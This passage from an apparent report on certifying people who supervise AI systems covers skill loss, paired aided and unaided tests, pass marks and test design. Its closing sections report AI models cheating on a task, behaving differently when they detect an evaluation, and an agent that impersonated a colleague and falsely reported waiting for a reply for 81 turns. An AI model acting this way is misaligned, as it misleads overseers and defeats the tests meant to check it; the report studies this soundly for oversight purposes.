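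A supervisor mostly keeps track of things and works out what has gone wrong, so the pilots' weak results in navigation and diagnosis matter more here than their good hand-flying. Casner and colleagues also found that pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors. They suggest that pilots may keep these skills by actively following what the automation does, but a correlation among 16 people cannot establish that. They also had no earlier scores for the same pilots and no comparison group who had flown without automation, so the study can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, only how they performed when tested.

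Supervisors may overestimate how well they could manage without help, so an employer can't rely on asking them. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. They believed they had kept a high level of skill, but on every manoeuvre they performed below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate.

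In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand to study what predicts unaided performance. They compared captains and first officers from short-haul fleets, who made 16 or 17 landings a month, with those from long-haul fleets, who made two or three. The long-haul pilots flew less accurately. Recent practice was a better predictor of accuracy than total flight experience or time since flight school.

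The researchers could not assign pilots to fleets at random, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. Even so, the result suggests that ten years in the job is poor evidence that a supervisor can still work without automation. It also supports the idea behind recent-practice rules like those for reactor operators, provided people use the relevant skill during their shifts.

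### Doctors without AI assistance

The best-known evidence on AI and skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark suspicious growths live on the screen. Doctors measure their performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that doctors performed without AI before and after their centres introduced it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Allowing for chance alone, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points.

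Because the study was observational, it cannot separate a loss of skill from changes in effort or in the mix of patients, as Gan and Gan (2026) note in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. The adenoma detection rate is the share of all examined patients in whom an adenoma was found. It is not a hit rate, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma, and it would also fall if fewer of the later patients had one. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats such before-and-after studies as a source of hypotheses and concludes that the evidence of harm does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

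A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 in each phase. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

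| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results had changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

This weakens the case that AI quickly erodes skill but does not rule out such a loss. For the experienced doctors, a fall from 28.3% to about 23% is still within the margin of error. They also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and 17 months of ordinary progress between the first and last phases could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Counting only growths of at least 5 millimetres would also miss a decline in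 spotting smaller ones.

Training with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at the later work of six doctors and linked training with AI to better results. With so few doctors and no random assignment, this is weak evidence at most. The colonoscopy studies disagree enough that an employer should not assume its supervisors' skills are either fading or safe, but it can find out by testing them.

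### Testing the same people with and without the checker

Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, propose testing people with and without their automation. In their example, a team that reviews software changes with an automated checker reviews one set of cases with the checker and a comparable set without it. Some cases contain errors planted on purpose, and the examiner records both the errors the team catches and its false alarms. The difference between the two results measures what the checker contributes.

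To make the two results comparable, Gan and Gan convert each one to d′ and square it. Under their assumptions, the squares add up:

d′² with the checker = d′² of the people alone + d′² of the checker alone

The squares of the d′ values add because the noise in independent sources of evidence partly cancels out. If the people alone had a d′ of 3 and the checker alone had a d′ of 4, together they would have a d′ of 5, since 3² + 4² = 5².

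In Gan and Gan's illustration, the team has a false-alarm rate of 5% both with and without the checker. It detects 91.1% of errors with the checker and 50.0% without it. Since z(5%) is −1.645, z(50%) is 0 and z(91.1%) is about 1.348,

d′ without the checker = 0 + 1.645 = 1.645

d′ with the checker ≈ 1.348 + 1.645 = 2.993

The squared d′ values are 2.71 and 8.96, so the checker contributes the difference, 6.25. Its own d′ is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5, so the checker alone would catch about 80% of the errors at the same false-alarm rate.

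Gan and Gan attribute 0.25 of the people's 2.71 to what someone without special training could do, and the other 2.46 to expertise. To catch 90% of errors without the checker, the team would need a d′ of about 2.926. That requires expertise of 8.31 (2.926² minus the 0.25), or about 3.4 times what the team has.

All of these are simulated values. Gan and Gan chose the numbers that went into the model for illustration and did not test any reviewers. The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

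- Suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for errors and for correct cases.
- The people and the checker make their mistakes independently.
- People combine the checker's evidence with their own in the best possible way.
- The checker gives a graded score. A plain pass or fail would throw some of its information away.

The third assumption is doubtful because people often defer to a checker, but an examiner can test it by scoring the checker alone on the same cases. If the checker's own d′² is 6.25 and using it raises the team's d′² by only 3, then either the team and the checker tend to miss the same errors or the team is not making full use of the checker's evidence. The method also doesn't measure time. A team that catches half the errors unaided but takes four times as long may be too slow to help in an outage, so the examiner should record how long each decision takes.

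The method is better suited to work that comes as separate cases, such as code changes or requests from cars, than to watching a map of moving drones.

Gan and Gan's model also predicts that a better checker can leave people less able to work without it. An organisation in the model pays for practice and training only as far as they reduce its total costs, which include all the harm from missed errors, and practice reduces those costs less when the checker catches more errors.

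| Checker | Errors caught with the checker | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The last column is higher because the organisation starts retraining as soon as the checker fails. These figures are also simulated, and a company that keeps up its training for other reasons may not follow the pattern. They are still a reason to repeat the unaided test some months after a major upgrade, when the aided scores will probably look better than ever.

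### How much skill to hold in reserve

Retraining takes time, so a company that starts it on the day the checker fails must at first rely on the skill its supervisors already have. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill they need. Suppose that supervisors need a skill level of 1 to meet the detection target without the checker, that they lose 10% of their skill each period (a month or a quarter, for example), and that new training first helps four periods after the failure.

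The existing skill has to last for the period in which the checker fails and the next three. Supervisors who start at exactly 1 meet the target at first, but then fall to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729. To still be at 1 in the fourth period, they must start at

1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

From there they fall to about 1.235, 1.111 and finally 1. Skill here means d′² above the untrained level, so a starting level of 1.372 does not mean catching 37% more errors.

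Supervisors need to be at 1.372 when the checker fails, which may be long after their last test. If the checker fails three periods after the test and they have had no practice since, they need to have scored 1 ÷ 0.9⁶, or about 1.88, on the test. A company could reduce this extra margin by testing more often or scheduling regular unaided practice.

The requirement also falls if trained people can arrive sooner, if working during the outage restores their skills, or if the company can safely stop its service. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park during the San Francisco blackout. A company that can do this quickly needs a much smaller reserve than one that has to keep its service running.

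Both the 10% loss and the four-period delay are hypothetical. A company can estimate the delay from how long its trainees take to become competent. The rate of loss is harder to measure because one test of ordinary length is too imprecise to detect a small decline. The company would have to pool results from many people or wait longer between tests. Gan and Gan propose a trial in which teams receive a checker in random order and take repeated tests without it. Randomizing the order would address the main weakness of the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues.

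### Are unaided tests unfair to people who use tools well?

Aided and unaided scores can each mislead when used alone. Supervisors normally work with an automated checker, so a test without it rewards a skill they seldom need. Someone who knows when to trust the checker and when to check it may be the best person on the shift and still get a mediocre unaided score. Three invented candidates show how an aided score alone can mislead. Each has a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the checker alone would catch about 80% of the errors.

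| Candidate | Errors caught unaided | Errors caught with the checker | Gain in d′² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 91% | 6.2 |
| Ben | 75% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Cara | 10% | 80% | 6.1 |

Ben scores highest on an unaided test, although Ana catches more errors in ordinary work. Ana scores highest on an aided test, but that test cannot distinguish Ben from Cara. If the checker fails, Ben will catch 75% of the errors and Cara will catch 10%.

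In the paired test, Ana makes good use of both the checker and her own judgement. Cara adds almost nothing to the checker's results and has to learn the underlying work. Ben catches 80% of the errors, which is what he would get by accepting every result from the checker. He would catch about 96% if he combined his judgement with the checker's results as assumed in the model, so he probably needs practice in overruling the checker.

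The gain should not be the score, since Cara's is nearly as large as Ana's only because Cara can do so little alone. A better test sets one minimum for aided work and another for any reduced state the supervisor could realistically face. If the company always grounds its drones when the assistant fails, it can drop the unaided minimum for detecting errors and instead test whether the supervisor can ground the fleet safely. The certificate should then be marked as valid only while the assistant is working.

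The aided half of a paired test should include seeded errors that the checker misses, because taking the checker away cannot show how somebody behaves when it is present and wrong. In the medical studies that Sánchez reviewed, accuracy fell sharply when the AI made incorrect suggestions or missed a cancer. If Ben catches 75% of such errors on his own but only 40% when the checker has marked the same kind of case as correct, he is deferring to it, and more unaided practice may not fix that.

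## Scoring the test and setting the pass mark

After a test session, the certifier has to use a long record of what the candidate did to decide whether to certify them. This requires choosing what counts toward the score, deciding which mistakes a candidate can make up for elsewhere, and setting the pass mark, the minimum score for certification. The test also needs enough seeded errors, because a score based on only a few depends heavily on luck.

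### What to record

When a candidate supervises several systems at once, the certifier should record six things.

| Measure | How to record it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | Share of all failures that the candidate handles within the time limit | Giving credit for a remark that something looks odd |
| False alarms | Needless interventions, per correct case or per hour | Leaving them out of the score |
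| Time to notice | From the start of the failure to the first action that fits it | Starting the clock at the alert |
| Time to a safe state | From the start of the failure until the system can do no more harm | Stopping the clock when the candidate gives the command |
| Order of handling | Which problem the candidate takes first, and what is waiting at that moment | Counting only how many problems the candidate solves |
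| Missed elsewhere | Failures that begin on other systems while the candidate is busy | Mixing them with failures that begin when the candidate is free |

The two times show different weaknesses. Suppose two candidates have the same time to a safe state, each getting a drone safely on the ground 110 seconds after its motor begins to fail. The first opened the drone's details after 40 seconds and took another 30 to order a landing. The second noticed nothing for 70 seconds, then ordered the landing at once. The first needs practice in deciding, and the second in scanning the fleet.

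Average response times can mislead because they leave out the failures a candidate misses. A candidate who catches ten failures in an average of 40 seconds looks slower than one who catches only the five most obvious in an average of 20 seconds. The certifier can avoid this by scoring the share of all failures that the candidate handles in time, so each miss lowers the score.

Someone watching a map has no fixed number of correct cases to judge, so the certifier has to count false alarms per hour or as a share of the planted events that look odd but are correct. Hit rates can be compared only at the same false-alarm rate, as *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) points out for sensors that detect structural damage. The certifier can require every candidate to stay within a false-alarm limit and then compare hit rates, or can use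 d′.

The examiner should check what actually happened to each system instead of relying on its log. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company ran three web tasks at once with AI agents. One task was to add a pizza to an online order, and one participant also added garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, but the cart contained only two.

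The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts at the pizza order, five of ten at collecting recipes, and ten of twelve at comparing the price of aquarium passes with daily tickets. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults. Nobody did these tasks one at a time for comparison, so the results don't show how many of the errors came from running three at once.

To measure how well a candidate keeps track of the other systems while one needs attention, a certification test can start some failures when the candidate is free and similar ones when the candidate is busy. Suppose a candidate catches all six failures that start when they are free, but only two of the six that start when they are busy. The overall hit rate of 67% doesn't show that this person often loses track of the other systems when one needs attention.

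### Must-pass items and averages

A plain average lets a candidate offset a dangerous weakness with easy points. Suppose a robotaxi test contains 60 routine requests and four problems that arise when too many cars request help at once. A candidate who gets every routine request right and all four overload problems wrong scores 60 out of 64, or 94%. To prevent this, the certifier can average scores only within each ability named on the certificate and set a separate minimum for each one.

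Some mistakes are serious enough to fail a candidate no matter how well they do on the rest of the test. An item should be must-pass if a mistake could cause serious, irreversible harm, the right action is clear, and the candidate has plenty of warning. Examples include a robotaxi agent approving a plan to pass a school bus with its stop sign extended, and a drone supervisor answering eight requests in order of arrival while the drone above a busy road runs out of safe flight time.

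Many good candidates will fail a test with even ten must-pass items. Someone who handles each item correctly 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of getting all ten right. Allowing one mistake raises their chance of passing to 91%, while someone who handles each item correctly 80% of the time still has only a 38% chance.

US reactor exams allow for this. Revision 12 of the NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, in effect since March 2022, changed how examiners choose critical tasks and grade serious mistakes. According to an NRC presentation on the revision, one "critical performance deficiency" loses a candidate three points, and more than one results in an unsatisfactory grade for the whole simulator test.

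Silent failures are usually poor must-pass items because even good supervisors miss some, so it is better to average the catch rate over several sessions. A supervisor who catches 80% of drones that descend at a wrong address would fail a must-pass item with one such drone one time in five. If the company can't tolerate even one miss, it needs another safeguard, such as software that compares the landing site with the order. The certifier can also average speed within the time limit and the quality of handovers.

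### An experiment with seeded coding errors

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether 36 people would catch defects in short Python programs written by a coding agent. Each person did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, and one with an obvious defect that failed them.

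The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. People could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. They handed over each program once it passed the checks and they were satisfied with it.

In one task, the program had to add up each gym member's charges and subtract any refunds. The silent defect was that it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

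People resolved the silent defect in 28 (39%) of 71 attempts, excluding one attempt that left no usable data. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the program met every requirement. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 to 34 (79%) of the 43 programs they handed over with the silent defect still in them.

Success varied widely between tasks. Nine of 12 people (75%) resolved the refund defect, but only one of 12 (8%) resolved a defect in a timetable program that merged two classes when one began exactly as the other ended. This gap had not shown up when the researchers piloted the tasks.

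People also did better in the second round. In the first, they resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%). They then saw how their three programs had done and, on new tasks, resolved 18 of 35 (51.4%). They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were more often able to reveal the defect, and they more often recognised it when it appeared.

A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. People resolved a silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came immediately after an obvious one, but in only one of 11 when one correct program came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this difference as suggestive, since only six people contributed those 11 attempts. Overall, people resolved about 40% of silent defects, whether the obvious defect in that round came before or after the silent one.

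These figures don't predict how many errors a supervisor would catch at work. Each person supervised only one agent, so nobody had to choose which one to watch. The programs were short, and some people said the stakes felt low. Two-thirds of the programs contained a defect, which is probably a far higher rate than at work and could make people more watchful. The experiment is more useful for checking the evidence that employers might be tempted to accept instead of a test.

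### Confidence, activity and experience

People's confidence ratings would have been almost useless for deciding whom to certify. In the first round, they averaged 4.30 on the silent-defect programs people got right and 4.12 on those they got wrong. After people saw their results, their confidence hardly changed in the second round.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat better. Someone who rated their checking higher than they usually did was more likely to have caught the defect. But people who generally gave high ratings were no more thorough than those who gave low ones, so a trainer could use the ratings to discuss one person's work but not to rank candidates.

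Better tools can raise confidence without making people noticeably more accurate. In a later experiment with 12 other people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the usual record of an agent's actions with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Accuracy was 73% with the usual record and 77% with the new display. When people wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the usual record and 4.8 with the new display. The experiment was too small to rule out a real gain in accuracy, but an employer should not assume that staff are more accurate because they feel surer of their decisions.

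Activity logs can show that somebody ran checks, but not whether those checks could have found the error. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in the 71 attempts.

| What people did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
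| Fixed it | 26 |

People resolved the other two defects differently. An employer who counted extra checks would have passed 65 of the 71 attempts, more than twice as many as succeeded.

Time spent on the task was more informative. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on fixing it. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they resolved the defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Neither measure would work as a score, because candidates who knew about it could raise their score by waiting. Measures of eye movement and heart activity did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

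Skill in the underlying work roughly predicted who would catch the silent defects, but experience with AI agents did not. Self-described beginners in Python resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The exact percentages are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern is a reason to doubt rules based on hours spent with the AI system.

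Inspectors who look for flaws in metal provide similar evidence. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) reports that experienced, certified inspectors rarely had a pass rate above 50% on their first attempt at a realistic demonstration test, which included some pieces from equipment removed from service. This shows that an employer could not have predicted the results from experience and existing certificates alone. It doesn't prove that half the inspectors were incompetent, because a low pass rate can also mean that the test is too strict.

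On a test form with the coding experiment's three easiest defects, an average participant would have caught about 1.7 of them, compared with about 0.7 on a form with the three hardest. Certifiers therefore need to try each seeded error on enough people to estimate its difficulty, which may take more than a small pilot, and then balance the difficulty of the forms. They should also place correct cases between an obvious failure and a silent one, so that the obvious failure does not put the candidate on guard.

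The improvement in the second round makes retests harder to interpret. Some of it may have been real learning, since people's checks became better targeted, but some may have come from discovering that the tasks contained traps, as one participant said. A certifier can reduce this problem by giving everyone a practice session with feedback before the first scored test, so that a better retest score is less likely to come from learning how the test works.

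### Do the examiners agree?

Software can score most of a supervisor's test if each failure has a precise measure, such as "orders drone 3 to hover within 60 seconds of its position freezing". The NRC's *Operator Licensing Programs* (2026), guidance on exams for newer reactor designs, calls for such measures for every event in a simulator scenario. Some questions still need judgement, such as whether a handover was clear or whether a candidate had good reason to reject an explanation.

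To find out whether examiners judge alike, the certifier can have two of them grade the same recordings independently. Their rate of agreement can be misleading when nearly all responses pass. For example, if each examiner fails 10 of 100 responses and they have only four of those failures in common, they still give the same grade to 88 responses.

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

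κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each examiner had passed 90% of responses at random, both would have passed 81% and both would have failed 1%, so they would have agreed on 82% by chance. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Dissanayake and colleagues had to judge what participants were trying to do when they wrote to the agent or ran a test. A second researcher independently classified about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first on 75% of it. The weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near agreement, was 0.63. That may be good enough for studying how groups behave, but if examiners disagreed about a quarter of the grades that decide certificates, borderline candidates could pass or fail because of who graded them.

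The NRC recommends that the same examiners grade all candidates. This makes the grading more consistent, but it can still be wrong if the examiners share a mistaken idea of a good response. The certifier can check for this by having them also grade recordings that other experts have already graded and explained. For candidates near the pass mark, a second examiner should grade the session without knowing the first result.

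### How many errors a test needs

Suppose an employer wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that a certified supervisor catches more than 90% of a certain kind of error. Then someone who catches exactly 90% should have at most a 5% chance of passing. That person has a 5.2% chance (0.9²⁸) of catching 28 errors in a row, which is slightly too high, and a 4.7% chance of catching 29. The test therefore needs 29 errors, and the candidate must catch them all. If the pass mark allows one miss, the test needs 46 errors.

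NASA uses the same standard for inspectors who look for cracks in critical metal parts of crewed spacecraft. An inspector who uses a special method must show 90% detection with 95% confidence, according to *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021). One approved way to show this requires at least 29 flawed specimens, plus others without flaws to count false alarms.

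This standard makes a wrongful pass unlikely but fails many good candidates. The table shows how often candidates with different true hit rates would pass four possible tests. The calculation assumes that all the errors are equally hard to catch and that catching one does not affect the chance of catching the next.

| Rule for passing | True hit rate 70% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 6 | 42% | 89% | 97% | Over 99% |
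| 17 of 20 | 11% | 87% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 29 of 29 | Under 1% | 5% | 23% | 75% |
| 45 of 46 | Under 1% | 5% | 32% | 92% |

Someone who catches 95% of errors deserves the certificate but would pass the 29-error test only 23% of the time. Even on a test with 100 errors, where passing means catching at least 96, this person would pass only 44% of the time. A short test with a lenient rule can pass people who miss too many errors. Someone who misses three errors in ten has a 42% chance of catching at least five of six.

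Few employers can test each supervisor on dozens of realistic silent failures, so most will have to make a weaker claim. With 95% confidence, a supervisor who catches 17 of 20 has a hit rate above about 66%, and one who catches six of six has a hit rate above about 61%. Reporting these lower bounds on a certificate would be more honest than describing its holder as at least 80% accurate after five catches out of six.

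The certifier can also test in two stages. Candidates who do very well or very badly on the first set of errors pass or fail immediately, and the rest get a second set. This saves time, but the certifier has to calculate the chance of a wrong decision across both stages, because the second set gives weak candidates another opportunity to pass by luck.

An employer can learn more about a whole team than about any one member. If 40 supervisors each face six errors and together catch 85% of the 240, the team's true catch rate is probably within about five percentage points of that. This helps the employer decide whether training works, even though six errors each are too few to reliably identify the weakest supervisor.

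Testing every inspector can take a lot of resources, so for some common inspection methods NASA instead publishes standard flaw sizes that most qualified inspectors should be able to find. Inspectors who do have to be tested individually must retake the test periodically (Prosser, 2023). A company with AI systems could similarly make some failures so obvious that nearly every trained supervisor catches them, and keep the long individual tests for failures it can't make obvious.

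Correct cases matter as much as errors. To show with 95% confidence that their false-alarm rate is below 5%, a person must review 59 correct cases without raising a false alarm.

The precision of d′ depends on the number of error cases and the number of correct cases. For a team that catches half the errors and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 cases of each kind estimates d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. The standard error is the typical difference, due to chance, between the estimate and the true value. If the estimate is 1.65, the true value is probably between about 1.2 and 2.1. Two candidates' scores would have to differ by about 0.7 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

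Most of this uncertainty comes from the correct cases, because only about five of the 100 produce a false alarm. Adding 300 correct cases reduces the standard error to 0.16, while adding 300 errors would reduce it only to 0.22. This helps the certifier because correct cases are usually easier to find.

### Expert judgement and known groups

A pass mark should mean that a candidate can do the job, not that they did better than other candidates. NRC guidance rejects pass marks based on rank for this reason. If a company's training is poor, even the top half of its trainees may be unsafe.

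In the Angoff method, experts imagine a supervisor who is only just competent. For each item, they estimate the chance that this person would get it right, and the average of the estimates becomes the pass mark. In this invented example, three experts rate four failures from a drone test.

| Failure | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position stops updating | 80% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
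| Assistant blames wind for a hot motor | 90% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Drone descends at the wrong address | 60% | 70% | 20% | 50% |
| Loose parcel during radio interference | 90% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Average | 80% | 75% | 55% | 70% |

The pass mark is 70%, but Expert A alone would have set it at 80% and Expert C at 55%. Expert C differs most from the others on the wrong-address item, so the experts should discuss it. Expert C may be remembering that this item follows a long quiet spell. Seeing how a trial group did on each item would also help, because experts' estimates of difficulty can be as far off as those from the pilot of the coding experiment.

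The method also has a more basic limit, which is that the experts estimate what a barely competent person would do, and that may not be safe enough. If they are right that such a person misses half the drones at wrong addresses, the pass mark is lowered because the item is hard, but the misses are just as dangerous. The company has to decide whether it can accept them.

The NRC accepts a pass mark of 80% or higher without further justification, because its exam standards for power reactors treat 80% as acceptable. A company should not use that figure for a supervisor's test without checking how hard the seeded errors are to catch. In the coding experiment, the group fell short of 80% even on the easiest silent defect.

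The known-groups method sets the pass mark using test results instead of predictions. The certifier gives the test to two groups, one that other evidence shows is ready for the job and one that it shows is not, then picks the mark that best separates them. For example, the certifier might give a test with 20 errors to 40 people in each group.

| Errors a candidate must catch | Ready people who fail | Unready people who pass |
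|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5% | 40% |
| 15 | 10% | 20% |
| 16 | 20% | 10% |
| 17 | 35% | 5% |

Deciding who belongs in the ready and unready groups is hard. Years in the job aren't a good enough basis, given the evidence about experience. A manager's opinion is better if the manager has watched the person deal with real failures. If the unready group consists of new trainees, some may fail because they can't find a button, which would make the test look better at measuring attention than it is. People who have trained on the console but haven't yet learned to find failures would make a fairer comparison.

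Each method can expose a fault in the other. If experts choose a mark of 14 and 40% of the unready people in the known groups reach it, the mark is probably too low, or the test has too many easy errors.

### Weighing a wrongful pass against a wrongful fail

No pass mark in the table avoids both kinds of mistake, so the certifier has to decide how much worse one is than the other. A wrongful pass puts someone in charge of systems they can't supervise. If a competent person fails, they may lose their job, and the company has fewer supervisors. This can also reduce safety if the company gives the remaining supervisors more systems.

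The choice also depends on how many candidates are ready. Suppose 200 people take the test, of whom 180 are ready and 20 are not. The last two columns show the total harm, counting each wrongful fail as 1 and each wrongful pass as 5 in one column and 20 in the other.

| Errors a candidate must catch | Wrongful fails | Wrongful passes | Harm if a wrongful pass counts as 5 | Harm if it counts as 20 |
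|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 9 | 8 | 49 | 169 |
| 15 | 18 | 4 | 38 | 98 |
| 16 | 36 | 2 | 46 | 76 |
| 17 | 63 | 1 | 68 | 83 |

The best mark is 15 if a wrongful pass is five times as bad as a wrongful fail, and 16 if it is 20 times as bad. A weight of 5 might suit drones over farmland, where a missed failure usually means losing a drone, and a higher one would suit robotaxis. These weights are judgements about harm and can't be calculated from statistics. The certifier should write them down before seeing any scores, so that nobody can adjust them to get a particular candidate through.

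Retakes make the test easier to pass. Someone who catches 70% of errors has a 42% chance of passing the five-of-six test on a single attempt, but an 80% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Under the NRC guidance, an operator who fails a periodic exam must have further training and then repeat the whole part they failed. For example, an operator who failed three of five practical tasks has to do five again, rather than just three.

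A company could also look at all of a candidate's attempts together. Someone who catches four of six errors, then four, then five has passed on the third attempt but has caught 13 of 18 overall, or 72%. The last result may deserve more weight if the candidate had substantial training between attempts, but not if they just came back the next day.

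## Systems that vary between runs and change between versions

Two candidates who take the same test may not face the same problem, because a system built on a language model can act differently each time it runs. It may make an error that one candidate misses, then make no error for the next, so a score can reflect luck. Developers also update these systems, sometimes within weeks of a test, so even an accurate score can go out of date when the candidate's ability has not changed.

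### Live systems, recorded runs and scripted failures

In the two-hour drone session, drone 14 descends over a playground instead of the customer's address. If the company's real AI flew the drones in the simulator, it might make that error for one candidate and deliver correctly for the next. The certifier can accept this variation, replay a recorded run that contains the error, or program the simulator to force the error at minute 85.

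| Type of test | Fairness | Realism | Response to the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live system | Low, because each candidate meets different events | High, unless the AI behaves differently in a simulator | Full |
| Recorded run | High, because everyone sees the same events | High until the candidate first intervenes | None |
| Scripted failure | High | Depends on how well the writer understands the system's errors | Whatever the writer has programmed |

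Recordings work well when candidates judge something finished, such as a code change, which looks the same whether an agent wrote it a minute ago or last month. They also work well for robotaxi requests, where the agent's part often ends within seconds. But a recording can't respond to orders. If a candidate tells drone 14 to hover, the recording will still show it descending. The simulator can instead play the recording until the first order, then hand the drones to a live system or a simple script. Every candidate then faces the same failure, but the consequences may differ, so the first decision should count for more than what follows.

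Scripts are often the only way to stage failures that are too rare to appear in the logs. But software agents can make errors that are hard to invent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A scenario writer would be unlikely to think of that, but a certifier could find it in a log and replay it.

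A certifier who prefers a live system should first check how often the system makes the intended error. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs each agent task five times with the same settings and excludes runs that broke down for technical reasons, such as exhausted credit. If the system makes the intended error in only two of five trial runs, many candidates will probably have nothing to catch.

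### Models that recognise a test

Another drawback of live systems is that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models did in a safety test of whether agents respect warnings and in comparable real work at OpenAI. All six did 10 to 37 percentage points worse in the test, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

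The agents' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain part of the gap. Agents that guessed correctly succeeded in 61% of attempts, compared with 23% for those that thought it tested resistance to malicious instructions. Telling agents the right or wrong purpose made a significant difference, but telling them only that they were being evaluated did not. The researchers could match test cases with real ones only approximately.

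Other models behave better when they are told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative experiment with two versions of an Anthropic model. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the instructions began by telling it that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

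A live AI in a simulator may therefore make more or fewer errors than candidates will meet at work. The certifier should compare the AI's error rate in the simulator with its rate in the company's logs, and repeat the comparison for each new version because the direction of the difference can change. Recordings of real work avoid most of this problem because there was no test for the AI to recognise.

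### Scoring what the supervisor could know

Suppose two candidates each receive a drone's request to land. One approves without opening the camera image, which shows a child under the drone, but the drone's own sensors stop it in time. The other checks the image, sees an empty garden, and approves. Two seconds later a child runs out and the drone hits her. An examiner who scored only the outcomes would pass the careless candidate and fail the careful one.

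The examiner should instead score each decision on the information that the candidate had, or could have found in the time available. It helps to write down the acceptable decisions before the session and to have someone who does not know the outcome grade any decision that needs judgement. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same decision, made with the same information, as better when it turned out well. Outcomes still matter when they depend on what the candidate did, such as whether a drone had enough battery left after the candidate delayed its landing.

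This rule also affects the choice of recordings. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of software agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A certifier could use those runs to test whether a candidate notices the evidence that the agents ignored. In the other 28% of runs, the record contained no such evidence, so a candidate who missed the error might have had no fair chance of catching it.

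The errors typically began about a fifth of the way through a run, but the visible failure came much later. If the certifier measures the time to notice from when the error began, candidates will lose marks for time when their screens showed nothing wrong. The certifier should start timing when the first usable evidence appears on the console.

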